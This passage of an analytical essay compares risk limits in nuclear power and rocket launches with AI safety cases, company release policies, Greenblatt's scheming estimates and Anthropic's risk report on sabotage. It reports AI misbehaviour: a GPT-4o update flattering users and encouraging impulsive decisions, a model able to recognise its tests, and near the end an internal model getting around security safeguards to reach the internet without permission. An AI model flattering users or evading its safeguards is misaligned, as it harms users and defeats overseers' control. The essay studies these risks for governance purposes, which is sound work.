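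A high number does not mean that the operators were careless, but regulators can use precursors to check whether the original estimates were too optimistic. If 100 reactors each have a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year, we should expect 0.002 core-damage accidents a year in total, and the probabilities from each year's precursors should on average add up to roughly that amount. If the sum is far higher year after year, the reactors are probably more dangerous than estimated, and regulators can learn this without waiting for an accident. Precursors might give similar warning of AI disasters, but only if people have some idea what else would have to go wrong for a small failure to become a catastrophic one.

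### If the rocket fails

The FAA's launch regulation, 14 CFR 450.101, limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. A rocket that might kill many people could still meet this limit if such an accident were unlikely enough.

The regulation therefore also requires protection against what it calls high consequence events. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists three ways a company can provide it. The company can use *flight abort*, which means ending the flight before a failing rocket endangers people. It can show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the company does not control. Or it can persuade the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough, given how much harm a failure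 would do.

The limit of one in 1,000 applies to *conditional expected casualties*, the number of casualties expected if the failure happens. Comparing two imaginary rockets shows how this limit differs from the overall one.

| | Rocket 1 | Rocket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failure | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Expected casualties if it happens | 0.001 | 10 |
| Expected casualties per launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

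Both rockets easily meet the overall limit, but Rocket 2 exceeds the conditional limit by a factor of 10,000. The two would rank equally under Harsanyi's sum if all casualties were equally bad. Rocket 2 would rank higher under the discounted ex post view, because it is less likely to hurt anyone. The launch rule is closer to catastrophe aversion, since it requires extra protection against a rare accident that would hurt many people at once.

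The conditional limit also depends less on how well a company can estimate its rocket's reliability. If Rocket 2's failure is 1,000 times as likely as its engineers think, its expected casualties are also 1,000 times as high, and the launch breaks the overall limit. Rocket 1's expected casualties from this failure would be at most 0.001 even if the failure were certain.

Probability still matters in the rule, because somebody has to decide which failures are reasonably foreseeable, and because the option of proving reliability lets a company rely on its rocket's flight record. That record can't support every claim, since no rocket has flown anywhere near the million times needed to check whether Rocket 2 is as safe as its engineers believe.

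The FAA also gives companies some flexibility in how they meet the conditional limit. Under earlier rules, every guided expendable rocket needed a highly reliable system for ending its flight. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a presentation on the current rule, explains that a rocket below the conditional limit does not need one for this purpose, though its operator may use one to meet other requirements. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guide for launch companies, also covers proposals for other, equally safe methods. The regulation does not allow such substitutes for most of its other safety criteria.

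### What engineers know about valves and rockets

AI companies cannot simply adopt these numbers, because they mostly lack the information the calculations require. Aircraft engineers start with the rates at which parts fail. The FAA tells them to use the steady failure rate of a mature part, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and to estimate it from the service history of similar parts where possible. An AI company may replace a model before it has much service history.

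Before designing an airplane in detail, aircraft engineers also list the ways each of its functions could fail. They can miss some failures, but they know what a valve or a rudder is supposed to do. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks its developer never considered, so the developer can't make a comparably complete list.

Even in aviation, some faults have no useful failure rate. The FAA's guide distinguishes failures, in which something stops working as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in a system's requirements or design. Some complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so engineers use *development assurance*, a set of planned checks meant to give confidence that errors have been found and corrected. The checks have to be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. The medicines assistant's dangerous dose is more like a design error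 than a worn valve. But development assurance depends on checking a system against detailed requirements, and developers train a language model instead of specifying its answers one by one.

It is also hard to make AI safeguards independent of each other. A second hydraulic pump is useful because it probably won't fail at the same moment as the first. A second copy of an AI model is a much weaker safeguard because it has the same flaws and may approve the same dangerous answer. A different model would probably be better, but it may still make some of the same mistakes if it was trained on similar data.

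The method behind the launch rule is easier to borrow, because a company can ask how much harm a flaw would do without first deciding how likely the flaw is. Suppose the company with the alarm should have put the chance of a flaw at 20 percent instead of 2. The risk at release was then four times the company's limit. A separate limit on the chance that a flawed model causes a catastrophe would have made the company consider that 10 percent chance before the release, however unlikely it thought a flaw was. But that chance is also hard to estimate. Launch engineers can calculate where debris would fall and count the people who live there, while nobody has an equally good way to calculate what a flawed AI model would do.

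## How AI safety cases argue that a risk is low enough

An AI company without reliable failure rates has to rely on tests, assumptions and expert judgment to show that its model is safe. A *safety case* combines these in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Much of the work on safety cases for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). No frontier company had published a safety case when *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* appeared in January 2025. Google DeepMind has since published one, and Anthropic has published something close to one.

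The method puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Even a developer that has followed a standard or run the best available tests has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

### From a release decision to a probability

Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

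1. Describe what the company wants to deploy, including the models, the other software and the human staff, and where it will operate.
2. Turn "no catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as someone stealing the model or using it to build a weapon of mass destruction.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who may modify the model will obey the terms of service.
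4. Break the system into smaller subsystems, such as one AI agent and the filter that checks its output.
5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The conclusion of a safety case is that the probability of a catastrophe during the *deployment window*, the period in which the system will operate, is below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example. To run the system longer, the developer must have it reassessed. The length of the window matters because a limit of 0.1 percent for every three months allows about 0.4 percent a year.

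Buhl and colleagues illustrate their version with a much stricter limit, which requires the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. If the 0.1 percent limit in the other example applied to a one-year window and a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people, it would allow 10,000 times as much risk. Both limits are only illustrations, but with the same evidence, a developer could meet the looser one and still be far from meeting the stricter one.

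### What happens if the tests missed something

If a model is not yet very dangerous, its developer can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. A *red team*, a group that looks for ways to misuse a system, lists what an attacker might do and designs tasks the model would need to be able to perform to help. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, the developer concludes that it can't help with the attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks.

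According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguments of this kind often depend on two premises: that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to do harm, and that evaluators will see early signs before a dangerous ability develops.

For more capable models, developers could argue that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would not cause one even though it could. Clymer and colleagues expect that people may eventually have to rely on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers.

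A single safety case can contain several kinds of claim. "The model failed the tasks" describes the evidence on the day of the decision. "It will still fail them in eleven months" is a forecast, which could turn out false if users write better software around the model. "If the model has this ability, the safeguards will stop anyone from misusing it" is a conditional claim, which can be true whether or not the model has the ability. The overall probability is an estimate, made on release day, that combines all of these claims.

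After a surprise, conditional claims are the most useful. Once the pharmacist's letter arrived, the company behind the medicines assistant needed to know what would protect patients if the assistant recommended a dangerous dose, because it could no longer rely on a claim that this never happens.

Developers can also limit how long a case applies. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the developer allows for a year's expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves more than that, the developer must prepare a new case.

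### A low total with a dangerous branch

Suppose a company wants to run a model for a year and accepts at most a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Its tests suggest that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but the company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they missed this ability. If they did, it thinks its safeguards have a 90 percent chance of working.

| | Probability | Risk of catastrophe if so | Contribution to total risk |
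|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the ability | 98 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0098 percent |
| Model has it, safeguards work | 1.8 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.0036 percent |
| Model has it, safeguards fail | 0.2 percent | 20 percent | 0.04 percent |
| Total | 100 percent | | 0.053 percent |

The total risk is about half the limit, but three-quarters of that risk comes from a branch with a probability of one in 500. If researchers discover during the year that the model does have the ability, the conditional risk rises to about 2.2 percent, 22 times the limit. If instead users get past the safeguards while nobody yet knows whether the model has the ability, the risk is about 0.41 percent, assuming safeguards are equally likely to fail whether or not the model has it. This is four times the limit, even though the model is probably harmless.

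A regulator who sees only the total can't distinguish this model from one whose risk would stay at 0.053 percent whatever anyone discovered. The company would also have to report the probability of each branch and the conditional risk in it, what evidence would show that it was in a bad branch, what it would do then, and how quickly. Clymer and colleagues make probabilities for the individual claims optional. Without them, "the model probably lacks the ability" and "the safeguards would probably work" can sound reassuring without showing how likely each claim is to be false.

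Aviation engineers have a way to make such branches visible. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway. Suppose regulators allow the aircraft to run off the side once in a million trips, and a tenth of its trips are on a wet runway at dusk. If it never ran off in other conditions, it could run off once in 100,000 wet-runway trips at dusk and still meet the overall target. Denney and Pai therefore derive separate targets for particular conditions, which engineers can check against experience.

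The argument itself may also be wrong, as the calculation behind the Trinity test might have been. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some doubt usually remains even when much of a safety case is strongly supported.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

AI companies mostly base release decisions on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. They rarely compare an estimate of risk with a risk threshold such as 0.1 percent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think risk thresholds are better in principle because they measure what people care about. Risk thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide how much risk is acceptable only after seeing how much its product carries.

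Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must keep risk below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh possible harm against the benefits of a model and the cost of making it safer. It is much easier to test whether a model can do a particular task.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company accepts an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and estimates a 5 percent chance each year that some group will attempt one. The capability threshold is then the level of ability that would raise such a group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, because 5 percent of 2 is 0.1. The company would look for tasks that indicate this level of ability, and it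 would require stronger safeguards for any model that can do them.

If the chance of an attempt later doubles, however, the same ability adds 0.2 percent, even though the model's test results haven't changed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more generally. They found that capability thresholds were still the usual substitute for risk thresholds two years later. In their view, such thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who wants to attack.

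Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately and seldom explain how they would combine the risks. A model with five unrelated risks, each just below 0.1 percent, has a total risk of nearly 0.5 percent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words like "severe" but gave no way to measure severity.

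Crossing a capability threshold is still a useful signal that a model's conditional risk has probably risen and that the company should reconsider the model. But a company that watches only for new abilities can miss a rise in risk from weaker safeguards or more determined attackers.

### Why Anthropic called it a risk report

In autumn 2025, Anthropic published a 60-page report on the risk that Claude Opus 4, a model it had released that May, would sabotage people's work. Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman discussed the report in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). He thought it was the first document from a leading AI company that one could reasonably call a safety case for *misalignment*, when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Bowman explained that Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" often implies rigorous methods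 based on decades of failure statistics in other industries, and AI safety has not reached that standard.

His team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it did not intend to cause one, and that people would notice and stop it if it tried. Each argument would have protected against a mistake in the others.

None of the arguments was strong enough. The model could already do considerable harm if nobody monitored it. It seemed to have no lasting harmful goals, but the team couldn't rule out rare lapses. The company also lacked some of the infrastructure needed for a convincing argument about safeguards.

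The team instead listed nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or government decisions. They gathered evidence for a few dozen smaller claims and used these claims to argue that each risk was low. An internal review team and METR, an independent nonprofit, disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

The investigation also found a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that was relevant to two or three of the nine pathways. Adding up the pathways' risks still gives an upper limit on the total risk, even if the pathways share a weakness. But discovering a shared weakness can raise several of those risks at once, so a safety case should list the claims that support more than one part of the argument.

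The report took about six months and came out long after the model, so it can't have been the basis for the original release. It could still help Anthropic decide whether to keep the model in use. The role of Google DeepMind's case is less clear. It argued that the company's models couldn't secretly pursue their own goals well enough to cause severe harm, and the company cited it in a document accompanying Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had informed the release or was only research. The difference matters because, as *Safety Cases Explained* points out, a company can test a model for dangerous abilities and still release it whatever the results.

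### Greenblatt's quarter of one percent

The systems that worry people most are much more capable than Claude Opus 4. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything a person can do remotely on a computer. He asked whether a company could make a *high-assurance* case for such AI, one showing that the company would add less than a 0.25 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the company's whole lifetime. Ideally, he would apply that limit to the entire industry combined.

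Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20 percent chance of making the case successfully if they built such AI within four years. They would have to protect the AI from theft by the most capable governments, and he thought no company was likely to manage this in time. They would also have to rule out *scheming*, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims.

Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence about scheming would look very favorable. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at about 3 percent. The company would have to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of 12 or 13 to get below 0.25 percent. He thought there was a 40 percent chance that safeguards couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without being too burdensome. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3 percent, still slightly too high. If his two estimates are independent,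 the chance of getting the risk down to even 0.3 percent in this way is 60 percent of 15 percent, or 9 percent.

Most of the difficulty is in proving that an AI is safe. Greenblatt could imagine an 80 percent chance that scheming would not be a problem, but with the company unable to tell whether it was. Even if the AI was in fact harmless, the company's evidence would still leave a 20 percent chance of scheming.

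He also doubted that failing to make a safety case would stop a company. A company that paused for years would fall behind its competitors, and he expected companies to continue even if they thought they were imposing a 5 percent existential risk every year. He did not think this would always be wrong, because a relatively responsible company might use its AI to reduce the danger from others. He therefore preferred research that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that would matter only if they indicated safety.

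These numbers are one person's judgments, and Greenblatt says estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. But his argument works even if the numbers are inexact. An expert who was four times as optimistic would put the probability of scheming at 0.75 percent after the same favorable evidence, and would still need to cut it by a factor of three.

The choice of limit is easier to question. Greenblatt bases the 0.25 percent limit on his own sense of what typical moral views would accept, and he has some sympathy for 1 percent. He thinks a safety case would be more feasible with a 5 percent limit, though it would probably still require the same protection against theft.

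Greenblatt also says that working on safety cases can have bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in safety engineering, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair defense of the method, but better-organized evidence would not necessarily be more favorable, and it wouldn't make an AI company any more willing to stop.

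### Keeping a case up to date

Clymer and colleagues already wanted auditors to keep checking after release whether a case still applied, and to revoke the system's certification if it didn't. *Dynamic safety cases* are meant to make this routine by linking their claims to measurements that continue while the system is in use.

In the imaginary case above, suppose new attacks convince the company that its safeguards have a 30 percent chance of failing instead of 10 percent. The total risk rises from 0.053 percent to about 0.13 percent. This is over the limit, even though nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't changed. A company that linked the claim about safeguards to its test results would immediately notice that the risk was now too high.

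*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI needs this more than older technologies do. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, sometimes only once it is in use. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not know when that model changes. Lee and colleagues propose a shared register of approved versions, checks by regulators or accredited outsiders, and software that updates a case after each round of testing.

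Updating also counters what Denney and Pai call *practical drift*. To get more aircraft through an airport, operators might relax one precaution and then another. Each change looks harmless as long as no accident happens, even though the risk is now above the level that regulators approved. The operators learn the wrong lesson from a good outcome, like people who treat a near miss as a success. Measuring how often each safeguard fails can reveal the extra risk before an accident happens.

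Stelling and colleagues called in 2025 for companies to specify in advance how much risk they will accept and which safeguards each level of model ability will require, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. A company should also commit to pausing if it can't put the required safeguards in place. In a safety case, the same principle would mean writing down which test results would count for and against safety before running the tests. The company would then find it harder to explain away a bad result, though it would need a way to add dangers it had not thought of.

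Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, argue that a safety case starts too late if the company has already built the model. They criticize most frontier AI cases for justifying the release of a finished system. Aerospace engineers consider a plane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not only because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues think an AI developer should likewise start its case before training, when it can still leave information about weapons out of the training data, and maintain the case until it retires the model. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety," a document that merely justifies what the company has already done.

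Feakins and colleagues also reject a proposal from Clymer and colleagues that outside experts should write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They point out that British defense officials considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea was originally to replace safety cases altogether. Despite this history, an opposing argument could still be useful for AI, where a developer is especially likely to have overlooked something.

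Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technologies, are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Starting a case earlier and updating it more often would help with dangers developers can recognize, but a case can't rule out unknown ones and may make people feel safer than they are.

### Six months from now

Even an up-to-date case is of little use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this will become more common as companies work faster and use AI to write their safety documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they suggest testing decision-makers with questions. For one question, the decision-maker imagines that the decision has turned out to be unsafe six months later, and explains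 what they might have misjudged and why. The decision-maker's colleagues then assess the answer and add anything new to the safety case.

This uses hindsight before the decision, when it can still change what people do. The planners in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment worried less about floods than the jurors who knew one had happened. Asking planners to imagine the flood might make them take it more seriously. In the biological weapon example, imagining the disaster could lead someone to ask what would happen if the tests had missed the ability and the safeguards then failed.

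The exercise is more useful for finding such a branch than for estimating its probability, because a vividly imagined disaster may seem more likely than it is. The wording also wrongly implies that a bad outcome must result from a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants to use an AI model to write software. The manufacturer can't simply rely on Google DeepMind's case, which covers use inside Google. Reviewers took that case to be about harms above $1 billion, while the manufacturer's limit is $10 million. The manufacturer's own safety claim lasts only three months and applies to one version of the model with particular supporting software and permissions. If any of these change, the company has to repeat its evaluation.

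The team wrote the test questions but had not yet given them to any decision-makers, so there is no evidence that imagining a failure leads to better decisions. They also listed what a decision-maker might not understand. One item was the source of the one-in-10,000 probability in the main safety claim. The entry for how well the decision-maker understood it was "not at all," although the decision depended on that number.

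## How AI companies decide on releases and revisit them

A safety case can show how risky a model seems, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much and what to do if the estimate rises. The leading AI companies have written policies for this, and most rely on *if-then commitments*. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, described these commitments in his 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. One of his examples is a model that could guide a person with little training through making a weapon of mass destruction.

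People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of a company if the ability never appears. The company decides now how it will act on evidence it doesn't yet have, like the company that planned to stop if its alarm sounded. An if-then commitment is therefore mainly about conditional risk. It is weaker than the conditional-risk standard, though, because its trigger is usually an ability rather than a level of risk, and because companies mostly check for the ability before release and less often while people are using the model.

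### The promise Anthropic gave up

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each level would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, which included programs called classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for material about chemical and biological weapons.

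The promise was about *absolute risk*, all the risk that a developer's own systems pose. A footnote in the October 2024 version made an exception based on *marginal risk*, the risk those systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the danger.

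In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the general promise. It now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and separately a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

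When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped. Some safeguards it had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A report by the research organization RAND had called protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible."

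Ambiguous tests are a poor reason for weaker safeguards. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold should allow for the possibility that it has, and Anthropic says it did so by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. It complained that ambiguous results would not persuade other companies or governments to act. The argument that some safeguards are impossible to implement is stronger, because promising them protects nobody, but the original policy's answer to that problem was to pause.

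### When five companies share a risk

The case for looking at marginal risk depends on the kind of disaster people fear. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The total risk is about 4.9 percent a year. If one company pauses, the total falls to about 3.9 percent, so that company's marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk, and its rivals' carelessness doesn't excuse it. Pausing would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk from each of the other four from 1 percent to more than about 1.25 percent. To justify continuing on the basis of marginal risk, Anthropic has to believe that pausing would raise its rivals' risk by roughly that much, for example because they would feel less pressure to be careful.

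Misuse is different because an attacker can switch to another model. Suppose terrorists have a 1 percent chance of success with help from any of five equally capable models, and no chance without one. Withdrawing a single model changes nothing, so each company's marginal risk is zero, although the five together create the entire 1 percent risk. Every company could use this argument to stay in the market. And if one company sells the only such model, its marginal risk falls to zero when a rival releases an equally dangerous one, even though nothing has become safer.

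On the ex ante view, a person's complaint depends on how much worse a company's choice makes that person's prospects. The relevant risk is therefore marginal, and on this view none of the five companies does wrong by releasing, although the five releases would be wrong if judged together. A similar problem arose when each of 35 releases stayed within a 2 percent limit. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that wants to know what difference its own pause would make, but a regulator who can stop all five companies needs to know the absolute risk.

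Anthropic's defenders can say that the company changed its promise openly and before it had to break it. The company considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the policy's purpose. It had also learned more about tests and governments since 2023. Adler and Sanchirico would call the company time-inconsistent only if it had foreseen the whole situation and still changed its mind.

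But competition was easy to foresee. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would lead rivals to adopt similar ones, and it must have considered that they might not. A promise to pause is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close. The new policy is a more honest account of what Anthropic will do, but it is a weaker assurance to the public because it no longer obliges the company to stop, however high the estimated risk from its own models.

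Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. A firm commitment would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which it gave as its reason for changing the policy.

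### Reports every three to six months

Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 but still lists version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current. The policy's main rules on assessing and reassessing models address different questions.

| Rule | What Anthropic has to do | What the rule assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Off-cycle update for a public model | Publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analyzed | Risk at release |
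| Off-cycle update for an internal model | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks | Conditional risk |
| Risk Report | Every three to six months, assess the remaining risk from its public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify it | Conditional risk |
| Review of past internal deployments | Discuss whether decisions made between reports appear reasonable in light of new information | A past decision, possibly in hindsight |
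| Marginal risk analysis | Compare its models and safeguards with competitors' if it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high | The difference its own models make |

None of these rules quite matches the philosophers' ex ante or ex post views, which compare what individual people stand to gain and lose. Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, which is closer to Harsanyi's sum. Like the ex post view, Anthropic starts with possible disasters, but it doesn't ask who would suffer in each one or whether that person's complaint should outweigh many small benefits.

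The Risk Reports come closest to a conditional-risk standard because they cover models already in use, and Anthropic must explain in each report why it is justified in continuing. It must also estimate absolute risk, even when it relies on marginal risk to justify its decision, so outsiders can at least see the risk that it no longer promises to keep low. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

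Under Anthropic's policy, new evidence about an old public model can't trigger an off-cycle update, though a new public model can. If users found a reliable way past the safeguards of a model released months ago, and the model's risk rose tenfold, the policy would not require a public analysis until the next Risk Report. Each report needs to be complete only up to a cutoff as much as 30 days before publication, so a discovery made just after the cutoff could wait almost seven months for the following report. Anthropic would presumably repair the safeguards much sooner, and it promises to try to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. But the policy sets no deadline for reassessing the model and no level of risk at which the company must withdraw it.

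The rule on past internal deployments could also confuse people, because it requires Anthropic to discuss whether its decisions "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information." Suppose that in March the company lets a model do research on its own because it estimates from tests that the chance of serious sabotage is 0.1 percent. In May, engineers discover that the model could recognize the tests, and they raise the estimate to 3 percent. The discovery is a good reason to restrict the model in May and to trust the tests less in future. It shows that the March decision was unreasonable only if the company should have checked in March whether the model could recognize the tests.

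Reviewers may make the same mistake as the jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment if they forget the distinction, or excuse every failure to look for risks if they apply it too generously. The company could make both errors less likely by writing down, on the day of each decision, its risk estimate, its evidence and the tests it decided not to run.

Thresholds can also change between reports. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the threshold is meant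 to detect runaway acceleration. Still, a company that keeps redefining a limit as its models approach it gives people reason to suspect that it will never conclude the limit has been crossed.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI must reassess an existing model if it significantly changes how people can use the model, for instance by letting customers train it further or by publishing it, and the earlier analysis no longer applies. It must also reassess a model if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable.

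OpenAI's triggers are broader than Anthropic's rule for off-cycle updates because they include changes to old models. But they are mostly OpenAI's own actions. They don't clearly cover cases where risk rises without any change by the company, such as when a determined group of attackers appears.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dealt more directly with the period after release. The company generally releases a model that has reached a critical level of ability only after a governance body has found its safety case adequate. After release, the company updates the safety case if necessary, as testers find weaknesses or its understanding of the threats changes, and it may also update the safeguards. With this process, the company comes closer to judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although "if necessary" leaves a lot to its discretion. Neither framework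 gave a probability of harm at which the company would have to withdraw a model.

Both companies also took competitors into account. OpenAI said it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said its decision to adopt some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's turn toward marginal risk in 2026 therefore brought it closer to the rest of the industry.

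### A flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later.

Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call."

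OpenAI watched the model over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

On the ex ante view, the release was wrong if OpenAI had a better option given the evidence at the time. It probably did, because the testers' unease was a reason to spend a few more days measuring flattery, and users would have lost very little by waiting. Users' approval in the trial was also a bad measure of how the release was likely to affect them, since people may enjoy flattery that harms them.

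The ex post view gives more weight to the worst cases. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If the update led even one in ten million of them to do something dangerous, such as stopping a medication they needed, the company should have expected about 50 such cases a week. Each of those people would have a far stronger complaint than anyone who had to keep using a slightly less agreeable chatbot.

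The conditional question is what OpenAI should have done on Sunday, given that it had released the model on Thursday. A safer version was ready and restoring it would barely inconvenience users, so leaving the flattering one in place would have been indefensible even if Thursday's decision had been perfect. OpenAI acted quickly by that standard. Judging the release by its outcome requires knowing what users did with the bad advice, which nobody fully knows. OpenAI had better reasons for calling its decision wrong. It had given too little weight to a warning and had not run an obvious test, and both would have been mistakes even if no user had noticed the flattery.

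OpenAI had published the new version of its Preparedness Framework only nine days before the update, but none of the framework's three kinds of danger covered this case. It responded by treating problems with a model's behavior as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

### Stopping after an incident and stopping before one

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet without permission. The company's safeguards should have kept the model off the internet, but after the incident the company knew that at least one of its models could defeat them.

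That finding is more informative about the next model than about the damage this one did. A more capable model would probably be at least as good at getting around the same safeguards, so the conditional risk of training it had risen, and delay was the right response whether or not the incident hurt anyone. On the hindsight view, an escape that did no harm would be a reason for confidence, which is the mistake people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments made about near misses. Under both the ex ante and ex post views, OpenAI would need to compare the delay with its alternatives, including continuing under stricter security, and could not rely on an estimate from before the escape.

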